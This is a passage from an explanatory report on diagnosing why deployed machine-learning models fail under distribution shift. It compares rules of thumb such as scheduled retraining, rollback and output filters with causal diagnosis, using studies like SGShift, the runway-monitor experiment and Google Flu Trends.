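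Sometimes the causal direction is fairly clear. Zhang and colleagues analysed tissue images from five hospitals. Pathologists had marked the tumours by looking at the images, so it is reasonable to say that the image determines the label. It is much harder to draw a correct causal graph for a table of thirty hospital measurements, many of which affect one another.

Shapley attribution also assumes that every relevant variable is in the data. When education was left out, the difference between West Virginia and Maryland looked like a change in how employment works. The overlap assumption requires that every situation in the new data was also possible in the old data. Otherwise the weight q(x)/p(x) has a zero in the denominator. DISDE handles such cases better because it puts them in its third term. Most of these methods also need labels from both periods, so a team that waits 37 days for its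 labels waits at least as long for its diagnosis.

SGShift manages with less. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, designed it for cases in which P(Y|X) has changed and few new labels are available. It needs no causal graph. It keeps the old model's prediction h(x) and learns only a correction to it:

g(E[Y|x]) = h(x) + δ_1x_1 + … + δ_nx_n,

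where g puts the expected outcome on the model's own scale, such as log-odds. A penalty on the size of the coefficients δ pushes most of them to zero, and the features left with non-zero coefficients are those whose relation to the outcome seems to have changed. A correction with a few terms takes far less data than a new model.

One version of the method guards against false discoveries by using artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs. A knockoff has the same statistical pattern as the original but carries no extra information about the outcome, so the method reports a feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy. In tests on hospital-cost data where the researchers had introduced the changes, this version found more than half of the altered features with 100 labelled new cases and more than 85% with 500. It also did well when most of the features had changed, although the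 method assumes that only a few have.

Lyu and colleagues also applied SGShift to three healthcare datasets with natural shifts. Corrections that used less than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, while reweighting for a changed mix of inputs recovered at most 15%. In the COVID-19 data, respiratory failure was the feature whose link to hospitalisation changed most after the Omicron variant appeared. It became a weaker sign of hospitalisation, which fits the clinical evidence that Omicron infects the lungs less readily.

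SGShift identifies where predictions have gone wrong, but the cause may lie elsewhere. In the sepsis example, it would probably list lactate whether the cause was the faulty analyser or a change in the disease itself. Lyu and colleagues leave separating these cases to future work. A hospital that gets such a result should check the analyser before paying for new labels.

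## Practitioners' rules of thumb compared with causal diagnosis

Engineers who maintain deployed models seldom have a causal graph and often cannot wait weeks for labels, so they mostly rely on rules of thumb, such as retraining every night or reverting to the previous version when something breaks. These rules are quick and often work, but each suits only some causes of failure, and engineers commonly apply them without knowing the cause.

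### How engineers choose a remedy

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for deployed models in fields such as self-driving cars, banking, advertising and chatbots. They published a fuller analysis of the interviews in 2024 as *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. They found the first participants through their own professional contacts, which favoured large companies and the western United States, so they advertised in online communities to reach smaller firms. Each video interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts by theme and stopped recruiting when new interviews added no new themes. Interviews with 18 volunteers can show what engineers do, but they can't establish how common each practice is.

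The engineers retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and none described a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One called the choice "finger to the wind". Another team's training run took three to four hours, so they started each run when the previous one finished. A third retrained daily so that a single job could process the new data and update the model, and so that nobody had to ask whether the model had gone stale.

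When a model made a conspicuous mistake, engineers often added a hand-written rule instead of retraining. One company's software for recognising names in text kept getting the Egyptian president's name wrong because people spell it in many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the training data, so an engineer added a rule that catches similar spellings. Another team's customer-service chatbot could invent a shop's opening hours, so the team blocked suggested replies that contained a time. Such rules accumulate, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved, since nobody could be sure what else would break. Several teams also kept an older or simpler model ready to take over when the main one failed.

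Many teams set alerts on every input and output, and most of the alerts were false alarms. "You typically ignore most alerts," said one engineer, who could remember only one critical alert in years. Others also complained of getting too many alerts, although experienced engineers preferred to look through the alerts themselves rather than silence them.

The engineers worried little about gradual drift because they found that frequent retraining took care of it. They had more trouble with missing or corrupted data. In one company's pipeline, half of a feature's fields had been missing for a long time before anyone noticed. To find such faults, engineers compared errors across groups of customers or, as one put it, "poked around" until they found the problem.

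More recent studies describe similar habits. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* surveyed 91 practitioners and found that retraining was a common response to both drift and falling performance, and that some teams triggered it automatically. About 40% of respondents needed at least three days to find and resolve a problem. Explanations of problems and their root causes made up 7% of the answers about what monitoring tools should do better, compared with 12% for recommended fixes and 19% for automatic set-up. Yet a tool can hardly recommend the right fix without some idea of the cause. *When to Retrain* (2026) also describes teams retraining nightly, when an alarm goes off or when someone notices a problem, but as background rather than as a finding.

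Large language models have changed the usual remedy, since many teams use another company's model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. They interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey responses about 86 systems in full or trial use. About 70% relied on writing prompts, or instructions, for an off-the-shelf model instead of adjusting its parameters. Some teams kept an old model running alongside its successor because the upgrade had broken parts of their system.

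Changing the prompt doesn't make the cause of a failure easier to find. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Many had plenty of evidence that something was wrong but could not tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model or the retrieval system that looks up documents for the model. If the retrieval system supplies an outdated price list, a better prompt will not produce the right price.

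### What each rule depends on

The table sets out what has to be true for each rule to work.

| Rule | What must be true of the cause | A case where it works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a schedule | The world has changed slowly, and recent records describe it correctly | Customers' tastes drift and labels arrive quickly | A fault corrupts the recent records |
| Add more data | The model has seen too few cases of the kind it gets wrong | Older patients were rare in the training data | The outcome depends on something nobody recorded |
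| Add the failed cases | The known failures represent the rest, and their labels are right | Customers start using a new product name | The inputs no longer contain the information needed |
| Roll back to an old version | The latest update caused the failure | The last training run used bad data | The world has changed, or the inputs are broken for both versions |
| Filter the output | Someone can recognise a bad output without knowing the right answer | A chatbot states opening hours it has no way of knowing | A risk score is too low but looks plausible |

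Rolling back is also an easy experiment. If the errors disappear when the old version is restored and nothing else changes, the update probably caused them. If they continue, the team can start looking at the inputs or the outside world. A filter leaves the model making the same mistake and doesn't help the team find the cause, because it blocks the same outputs whatever produced them.

Engineers can also use failed cases for testing, which requires less knowledge of the cause. At one company in the Berkeley interviews, three people met weekly to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar cases. The team added these to its validation data so it could check whether the next version made the same kind of mistake.

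Even a careful method of deciding when to retrain can leave out the cause. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost.

The churn cost is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed, including computing and the risk of new errors. The bias cost is the cost of not retraining when something has changed. If the churn cost is $2,000 and the bias cost is $20,000, the team should retrain once it considers a shift more than 10% likely. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) points out that these costs are hard to specify.

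The inequality also assumes that retraining will remove most of the errors. If it removes only a fraction r of the bias cost, the threshold rises to churn cost / (r × bias cost). With r = 0.4, the team should wait until a shift is 25% likely. With r below 0.1, retraining would cost more than it saved even if a shift were certain. To estimate r, a team needs some idea of the cause or a record of how well retraining has worked on similar problems.

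### A direct comparison on a simulated runway

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared generic retraining with remedies matched to the cause of failure in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*. In a flight simulator, a model used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error, and a controller used these estimates to steer. The researchers either added random noise to the images, to imitate a deteriorating camera, or switched to images from an airport absent from the training data. The right remedy was to replace the camera in the first case and to retrain with extra weight on the most recent images in the second.

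Two monitors, one checking the images and the other the outputs, distinguished the problems. Camera noise changes the images but should leave the aircraft's actual positions largely unchanged, while a new runway changes both. Each monitor used a neural network trained to tell old data from new. The monitor's score starts at 1, and each correct guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong guess by about 0.54. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess at random, so the score stays level on average and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 100. The correct alarm went off after an average of 15 samples for the noise and 22 for the new airport.

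The model's mean squared error was 0.17 before either problem began. These are the errors afterwards, averaged over 100 trials.

| Problem | No remedy | Generic retraining | Remedy for the other problem | Matched remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 (weighted retraining) | 0.175 (new camera) |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 (new camera) | 0.225 (weighted retraining) |

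Generic retraining removed 47% of the extra error caused by noise and 57% of that caused by the new airport. The matched remedies removed 99% and 91%.

Weighted retraining was the wrong remedy for the noisy camera, yet it removed 64% of the extra error, more than generic retraining did. A team that had not diagnosed the problem might take this as progress and keep retraining while the camera got worse. A lower error after retraining is therefore weak evidence that lack of training was the cause.

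The experiment's design favoured diagnosis, because the researchers had created both problems and knew the remedy for each. Replacing a camera in a simulator presumably just removes the added noise, so an almost complete recovery was to be expected. Camera noise also eventually set off the output alarm as well as the camera alarm, so the diagnosis depended on which came first. When the researchers added a third monitor for changes in brightness, it was the first to respond to such changes 89% of the time. In the other 11%, the camera alarm came first, which would have led a team to replace a working camera.

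Hindy and colleagues also compared their monitors with scheduled maintenance. This time problems arose at random, and maintenance applied every remedy at fixed intervals, whether or not anything was wrong. When problems arose about once every 100 steps and maintenance was equally frequent, the average error was 0.301 with the schedule and 0.259 with the monitors. Maintenance every 50 steps did better than the monitors, at 0.248 against 0.281. But the aircraft crashed several times per run on average under every schedule tested, and never with the monitors. Maintenance always included the right remedy, so these crashes resulted from waiting for it rather than from a wrong diagnosis. A problem that began just after maintenance could cause a crash within 45 steps.

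### One model in two hospitals

Knowing the cause can also help a team find remedies it would not otherwise consider. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that identifies patients at high risk of catching a contagious gut infection in hospital. It works well at hospital A, a large specialist centre, but badly at hospital B, a rural community hospital. An investigation finds that hospital A has an antibiotic stewardship policy to limit unnecessary prescriptions, while hospital B has none. Antibiotics can make gut infections more likely, so two patients with the same recorded inputs may face different risks in the two hospitals.

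Suppose that among patients with a certain set of readings, 4% catch the infection at hospital A and 12% at hospital B. If the hospitals follow the rule of adding more data and pool equal numbers of these patients, the retrained model will predict an 8% risk for all of them. That is too high at hospital A, where the model used to be right, and still too low at hospital B.

Once the team knows about the policy, it has better options. It can train a separate model for hospital B, or it can add each patient's antibiotic treatment to the inputs before pooling the records. Hospital B could also adopt its own stewardship policy, which might prevent some infections and make the model more accurate there.

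The explanation is useful at hospital A too, even though the model works there. If the hospital drops its policy, staff will know before errors appear that the model needs updating. Futoma and colleagues add that the model might also suit hospital C, a neighbouring specialist centre with very similar practices. Accuracy figures from A and B alone would support neither prediction. Futoma and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals should ask how, when and why a model works instead of demanding one that works everywhere.

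Still, with enough labelled cases, hospital B could have retrained the model on its own patients and got good predictions without anyone learning about the antibiotic policy.

### When the rules are good enough

If plain retraining works, diagnosing the failure is extra work. Engineers in the Berkeley interviews reported that regular retraining had kept gradual drift under control, and some evidence suggests that waiting for detected drift before retraining adds little. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of models that forecast demand for computing capacity, found that retraining only when a detector signalled drift was usually about as accurate as retraining monthly, and in one case significantly less accurate. Rules of thumb also let a team act sooner, for example by rolling back a model while still waiting for the labels that a diagnosis would need.

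A wrong diagnosis can also lead to worse results than no diagnosis. At the new airport in the taxiing experiment, the error was 0.430 after generic retraining, 0.225 after the right targeted remedy, and 0.759 after the wrong one. A team choosing between the two targeted remedies would have to be right more than 62% of the time to beat generic retraining on average. With the noisy camera, even the wrong targeted remedy beat generic retraining.

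Causal knowledge is often too incomplete for a confident diagnosis. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that it can be hard to tell whether a statistical relationship is meaningful or spurious, so making a model robust typically involves trial and error. Causal graphs are also slow to draw and easy to get wrong.

Trial and error is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the team quickly finds out whether a change has worked. A service that recommends songs can try a new model on a few users and withdraw it the next day. A hospital has less room to experiment with a sepsis score, because a patient whose sepsis is missed can die. Even there, it makes sense to roll back first, provided that someone investigates the cause afterwards.

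### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify trusting a model or whether someone must also understand why it works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend the first view for computer simulations, which can be too complex for anyone to follow fully. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people may trust a simulation's results if a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability can come from formal checks and validation, tests under varied conditions, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

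*Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the view to algorithms more generally and contrasts it with the demand for access to their inner workings. It gives the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals. Transparency would justify believing the result even though external evidence shows that the algorithm is unreliable, so an explanation can make a bad model more convincing. Grote and colleagues add that the leading tools for explaining models sometimes disagree with one another and can be plainly wrong.

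The main difficulty for reliabilism is deciding which circumstances a model's record covers. Grote and colleagues describe answers from two philosophers. Vandenburgh argues that accurate predictions do not amount to knowledge unless the model uses the right features and would also predict well if circumstances were different. Buijsman asks only for reliability across a local range of similar circumstances, wide enough that the model is not right by accident. The infection model's record could justify using it at hospital A by Buijsman's standard, but might not by Vandenburgh's, since the model would fail if the antibiotic policy changed. Even Buijsman's standard requires someone to judge which circumstances are similar, and hospital B, not knowing about the policy, might reasonably have thought itself similar enough.

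Retraining makes a model's track record harder to use, because the new model has no history of its own. A team can still cite the many times retraining has worked before, but those cases are relevant only if the present failure resembles the earlier ones.

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that no record can justify such an assumption without circularity. To infer from past successes that a method will keep working, people have to assume that future conditions will resemble past ones, and their only evidence for this is that they have done so until now. Spelda and Stritecky therefore propose a weaker claim, based on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Instead of calling any method reliable, people can combine the predictions of several methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. For m methods and n rounds of predictions, the combination's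 success rate falls short of the best single method's by at most

1.78 × √(ln m / n).

With five methods, the combination falls short of the best one by at most 23 percentage points after 100 rounds and 7 points after 1,000. This limit holds however the world changes, as long as each round's outcome becomes known. But if all five methods use lactate readings from the same broken analyser, they can all fail together. The combination will then fail too, because it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best of them.

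## Retraining on recent data

Retraining on recent data assumes that the newest records resemble the cases the model will be used on next. Even when they do, the old model may not need refitting. Sometimes it is enough to reweight the old data or change one number in the model's output. In other cases, nothing will help until new labels arrive.

### What each kind of shift requires

In an input shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so the labels on old cases are still correct. Whether the model needs refitting depends on whether it can represent P(Y|X). Statisticians call a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces P(Y|X), and misspecified if none does.

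Suppose patients' risk rises faster after age 70, but a hospital's model can only fit a straight line to the relationship between age and risk. The hospital trains the model on mostly younger patients and then uses it at a new site where most patients are older.

| Age | True risk | Share in training | Share at new site | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4% | 45% | 10% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
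| 70 | 6% | 45% | 45% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 80 | 14% | 10% | 45% | 11.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary fit is most accurate for the 60-year-olds, who were common in training, and underestimates the risk of the 80-year-olds by almost 3 points. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the reweighting described earlier, also called importance weighting. It chooses the parameters θ that minimise

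Σ [q(x_i)/p(x_i)] × L(y_i, f_θ(x_i)),

where p and q are again the frequencies of an input in training and in deployment. The weighted sum estimates the loss at the new site. In the example, the 80-year-olds get a weight of 4.5 and the 60-year-olds a weight of 0.22. The average squared error at the new site falls from 4.4 to 1.7 squared percentage points. The line still can't bend, so the improvement for older patients comes at the expense of the younger ones.

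Given enough data, a model with a separate estimate for each age would learn 4%, 6% and 14% from either population, so it would not need refitting. Weighting would make it less precise, because 1,000 patients with the weights above carry about as much information as 400 equally weighted ones. Shimodaira showed that the unweighted fit is better in large samples if the model is correctly specified, and proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 as a compromise for the cases in between.

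In a label shift, correcting the odds is enough, as in the outbreak example. If the frequency of the outcome moves from π to π′, the general formula is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

A model trained on data in which 10% of cases were positive gives a patient a score of 0.50, or odds of 1. At a site where only 2% of cases are positive, the patient's odds become (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.184, a probability of about 0.155. A clinician who treats patients with scores above 0.30 would treat this patient even though the corrected probability is below that threshold.

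A team can estimate the new frequency of positives before any labels arrive. Suppose the model flags 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. If it now flags 11.4% of all cases, the share of positives is (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 2%. But a small change in the model's flagging rates can make this estimate badly wrong. If something else has changed and the model now flags 12% of negatives, it will flag about 13.4% of all cases, and the same calculation will give 4.8% when the true share is still 2%.

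Changed class frequencies can also make a sound model look broken. In an appendix, the August 2026 paper *Why2Speak* traces an apparent collapse after fine-tuning to mismatched class frequencies. A hypothetical model that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives is right in 89% of the cases it flags when half the test set is positive, but in only 30% when 5% of the data is positive. A team that compared these figures might retrain a model that had not changed.

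Clinical records suggest that this kind of drift is common. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues followed seven models of kidney injury in hospital patients for nine years after training. All seven still ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated risk, and the overestimates were closely linked to changes in how often the injury occurred. This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that full refitting of clinical models never did better than recalibration. But recalibration may not always be enough, because Davis and colleagues also found that the relation between some predictors and the outcome had changed, which affected some types of model more than others.

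Concept shift calls for new labels. Suppose this year's loan applicants look exactly like last year's. Defaults among the self-employed could still have doubled, and reweighting old cases would not reveal the change. If a bank needs a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, it must train on applications at least a year old, however often it retrains.

### How far back the data should reach

Once new labels exist, the team has to decide how many of the old ones to keep. A longer window of data gives less noisy estimates because it contains more cases, but the older cases may reflect conditions that have passed.

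Suppose a lender estimates the default rate of one type of customer from 100 completed loans a month. The rate is near 10% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. An average over the last *w* months lags the current rate by about half the window, so it is about 0.1*w* percentage points too low. Its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/(100*w*)).

| Window | Error from old data | Error from chance | Combined |
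|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 8 months | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 24 months | 2.4 points | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |

With *n* cases a month, a variance *v* per case and a drift of *d* a month, the best window is the cube root of 2*v*/(*nd*²), here just under 8 months. With ten times as many loans, it would be less than 4 months. The formula assumes a steady drift. After a sudden change, the best window starts at the change and grows as new data arrive. If old conditions return every winter, last winter's records may be more useful than last month's.

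Data from the same season a year earlier may help a model less than more recent data. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of demand in a Munich district heating network, which pipes heat from a central plant to nearby buildings. Two of the models were foundation models that read recent data before each forecast instead of being retrained. For hourly forecasts a day ahead, both did best with the last 12 weeks of data, and a full year was no better. The researchers then gave one of these models 6 recent weeks plus 6 weeks from the same season a year earlier. Its error was 12.69% of average demand, compared with 11.69% for 12 recent weeks under the same settings. Heat demand is strongly seasonal, but the network was growing, so the older data may have reflected a smaller system. These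 tests covered only three selected weeks.

### Schedules and alarms

Teams that retrain regularly can do so on a schedule or in response to a signal. *When to Retrain* compares the two approaches in 3,933 simulated deployments. In its main experiment, a simple linear classifier classifies a stream of 10,000 artificial cases, and the relation between inputs and labels changes halfway through. The model does not change between retrainings. Each policy is limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model takes effect after a delay of 11 to 520 cases.

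The periodic policy retrains at regular intervals. The error-triggered policy retrains when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeds 27%. The drift-triggered policy retrains when ADWIN, an algorithm that compares earlier and later stretches of the error record, finds a larger difference than chance would explain. The reported accuracy is the average after the change.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
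|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error-triggered | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

Retraining on a fixed schedule did clearly better than retraining after an alarm when the change was sudden or gradual. Retraining after an alarm did better when the relation between inputs and outcomes switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, presumably because an alarm tends to go off just after a switch, while scheduled retraining matches the switches only by luck. This second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

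The triggers did worse mainly because of when they retrained. With the shortest delay, the error-triggered policy used its whole allowance of retrainings on random fluctuations before the change and had none left afterwards. ADWIN, by contrast, barely reacted to gradual change. A slower pipeline helped the error trigger because the policy could not start a new retraining while another was under way. The longest delay therefore blocked many false alarms and left some retrainings for later, which raised accuracy after a sudden change from 0.493 to 0.717. A team that tested this trigger only on a slow pipeline might think it worked well, then find that faster training made the system worse.

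Delay can also disrupt a retraining schedule. With 20 retrainings planned, one every 500 cases, a delay of 520 cases meant that every other retraining had to be skipped.

These results depend on the limit on retraining. Without it, an error trigger that had fired too early could fire again. They also depend on freezing the model. When the classifier made a small adjustment after every labelled case, periodic retraining reached 0.771 and never retraining reached 0.774. Such adjustments require each label to arrive immediately, which rules them out for the bank. It is also unclear whether the result would carry over from a linear classifier to large neural networks.

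Retraining triggered by drift worked better on malware, which evolves quickly because its writers want to evade detection. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) ran 400 experiments on Android malware dated between 2005 and 2020. They trained four kinds of classifier to tell one malware family from another, and fed in samples from one of the families in date order, 50 at a time. Retraining only when a detector signalled drift was far more accurate than never retraining. It was slightly less accurate than retraining on every batch, but required fewer models.

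The difference from the simulated streams is smaller than it seems. The periodic policy in the malware study retrained at every opportunity, so a trigger could save work but was unlikely to be more accurate. New models took effect immediately, and labelled samples from the new batch were always available. The study also tuned the classifiers on the test samples because it had so few, which makes the accuracy figures optimistic. Its classifiers told two malware families apart, whereas a phone's security app has to tell malware from harmless software.

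An alarm can also be used to choose between remedies. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares policies over nine yearly rounds, using 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. The paper's policy leaves the model unchanged when the inputs have drifted little. When drift is moderate, it recalibrates the model if the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate. When drift is severe, it retrains the model on the previous three years of data, and also recalibrates it if performance has fallen. Assuming that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, this policy cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers.

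Rahman and Tabassum aimed for stability, which they measured by how much the AUROC and calibration error changed from year to year. By that measure, a model that is equally bad every year is perfectly stable. They also chose the drift thresholds by trying many on the same nine years they used to judge the policy, so a lender that had to set its thresholds in advance would probably save less.

Input drift is a doubtful reason to retrain. *When to Retrain* examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, yet the fraud model showed no consistent loss of performance. ADWIN, which monitors errors instead of inputs, did no better on this data. Fraud was so rare and the error record so erratic that ADWIN used its entire retraining allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

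### Weighing the cost of a retrain

Whether a given loss of accuracy justifies retraining depends on what mistakes cost. Regol and colleagues write the total cost of a schedule, in units of what it would cost to get every prediction in one period wrong, as

C = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods), with α = c/(eN).

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one mistake and N the number of predictions per period. Suppose retraining costs $5,000, a mistake costs $10 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month. Then α = c/(eN) = 0.05. Retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by more than 5 percentage points for one month, or by 1 point for more than five months.

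They also derive a limit on how often the best schedule can retrain over T periods:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L),

where L is the most that the error rate can change when the training data are one period fresher. If L is half a point and T is 12 months, the limit is 8 retrainings. If each retraining needed expert validation and cost $100,000, α would be 1 and the right-hand side would be negative, so the team shouldn't retrain at all that year. The limit is generous. It can show that retraining isn't worth it, but a schedule that stays within it may still be wasteful.

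Regol and colleagues' method chooses when to retrain by using changes in earlier models' error rates over time to forecast the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained. It then compares a cautious estimate of the total cost with and without retraining now. The method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets they tested. One task was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall.

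| Electricity prices | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Cost forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often regardless of the cost of retraining, which it doesn't take into account. The forecasting method adjusted to the cost, although it was too cautious when retraining was cheap. It assumes that future models will deteriorate much as past ones did, so it has little basis for predicting new kinds of failure.

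### How much retraining recovers

Retraining can help one model and harm another on the same data. Spoek and colleagues also trained conventional forecasting models on the Munich network's 2020 data and tracked their performance from 2021 to 2024. They left one copy of each model unchanged and refitted the other from scratch on the preceding year's data whenever a detector signalled drift, which happened 149 times. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of the error, as a percentage of average heat demand.

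| Model | Trained once | Refitted after alarms |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 30.03% | 19.31% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 26.21% | 18.81% |
| DeepAR (recurrent neural network) | 20.34% | 16.38% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 16.94% | 16.57% |
| DLinear (linear model) | 18.99% | 19.79% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 19.23% | 19.97% |

All these models faced the same growing network, so the shift alone can't explain why retraining cut XGBoost's error by a third but made DLinear slightly worse. The models that improved most were those whose performance had degraded most over time. For models that had degraded little, a year of recent data may have added little new information, and every refit adds some chance variation. Spoek and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

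More alarms did not mean a greater benefit from refitting. Averaged over eight models, refitting reduced the error by 4.4% in 2021, when the detector fired 65 times, and by 18.4% in 2024, when it fired 31 times. The age of the unrefitted models probably mattered more. The study had no models refitted on a fixed schedule, so it provides no evidence that the alarms came at good times to refit. The two foundation models, which were never retrained on the network's data, had lower errors over the four years (14.33% and 14.83%) than any of the refitted models.

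Retraining did much less for the worst-affected model in the supply-chain study of the pandemic. Lee retrained three badly affected models every quarter and measured their coverage again. Coverage rose by 18.9 points for shipping conditions and by 15.5 points for payment terms, but only from 0.0% to 2.2%, against a target of 90%, for predicting which sales group would handle an order. Each result comes from a single training run, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests, so even the larger gains are uncertain.

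Retraining may have failed for the sales-group model because the model relied mainly on the sales document number. Learning which group handled one document number doesn't help it predict the group for another, and next quarter's documents will have new numbers. This can't be the full explanation, because the shipping model also relied mainly on the document number, and retraining improved it.

Lee also tried a different way of building the models' sets of possible answers, without retraining on newer data. This reduced the sales-group model's loss of coverage from 73.5 points to 10.4, but the new sets contained an average of 232 of the 459 possible sales groups. Someone monitoring only coverage would have seen most of the loss reversed, even though a clerk routing an order would still have had to choose among about half the groups.

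### How retraining hides a fault

Retraining can mask a pipeline fault, as the failed join at the music service showed, and it can also make the eventual repair look like a mistake. Suppose every blood analyser in a hospital starts to report half the true lactate value, and a retrained model compensates by doubling the weight it gives to lactate. When a technician repairs the analysers, lactate counts twice as much as it should. On a dashboard, the repair looks like the cause of the failure, and someone may well ask the technician to undo it.

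It is worse if the fault affects only half the readings and the records don't show which. The model now needs one multiplier for both kinds. If the fault strikes at random, the multiplier that gives the smallest squared error in the lactate values is

(1 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/4) = 1.2.

Before retraining, the model used lactate values that were right for the half of patients with correct readings and 50% too low for the half with faulty ones. After retraining, the values it effectively uses are 20% too high for the first group and 40% too low for the second. The average squared error falls by a fifth, so the retraining looks like a modest success, even though the model no longer has the right value for any patient.

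Retraining every night makes this kind of masking more likely, because the model may adapt before the error rate has stayed high long enough for anyone to investigate. The pipeline records described earlier can reveal the fault, but only if someone checks them before the new model goes live. If a faulty model is already live, the team needs to repair the data and retrain on the corrected records. Under Regol and colleagues' formula, any fall in measured error counts as a gain, so using it does not prevent this problem.

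Retraining can also make a model worse for a small group while improving its average performance. Training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 5% of the cases has about 5% of the influence on the result. Suppose retraining lowers the error rate from 12% to 8% for most customers but raises it from 12% to 30% for a group of that size. The overall rate still falls, to 9.1%. In Singh and colleagues' census example, full retraining similarly improved the average but left one subgroup with rankings that were worse than chance. A short window increases the risk, because a training set of 2,000 recent cases would include only about 100 people from the group, perhaps too few for the model to learn what sets them apart.

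The feedback described earlier, in which staff prevent the outcome that the model predicted, also corrupts recent records. Retraining more often only exposes the model to the corrupted records sooner.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of repeated retuning is Google Flu Trends, a service that Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from web searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, after a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers looked for search terms whose popularity had followed the CDC's figures and used them to estimate the current week's share.

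Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model that year. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the revised version instead overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013, its estimates were more than double the CDC's figure.

Lazer and colleagues suggested two causes. First, the engineers had compared some 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so many terms were bound to match by chance or because, like those about high-school basketball, they were popular in winter. The original model was partly a detector of winter, which would explain why it missed an outbreak in spring. Second, Google had kept changing its search engine. It began to suggest further search terms and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed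 in symptoms, and both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any rise in illness. In this report's terms, the model relied on shortcuts, and the way its inputs arose changed. Outsiders couldn't confirm how much each contributed, because Google never published the full list of search terms.

Refitting Google Flu Trends to newer data could adjust the weights on the search terms, but it could not identify when people were searching for some other reason. The model's errors were similar from one week to the next and followed the seasons, so the CDC's latest report, though late, could be used to estimate roughly how far off the model was likely to be. Google's revisions had not used this information. Lazer and colleagues compared three forecasts on weeks not used to fit them. The mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a simple projection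 from the CDC's own delayed figures, and 0.232 for the two combined. Google revised the model again in 2013, began to include CDC data in 2014, and stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

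## Failures in conditions the training data did not cover

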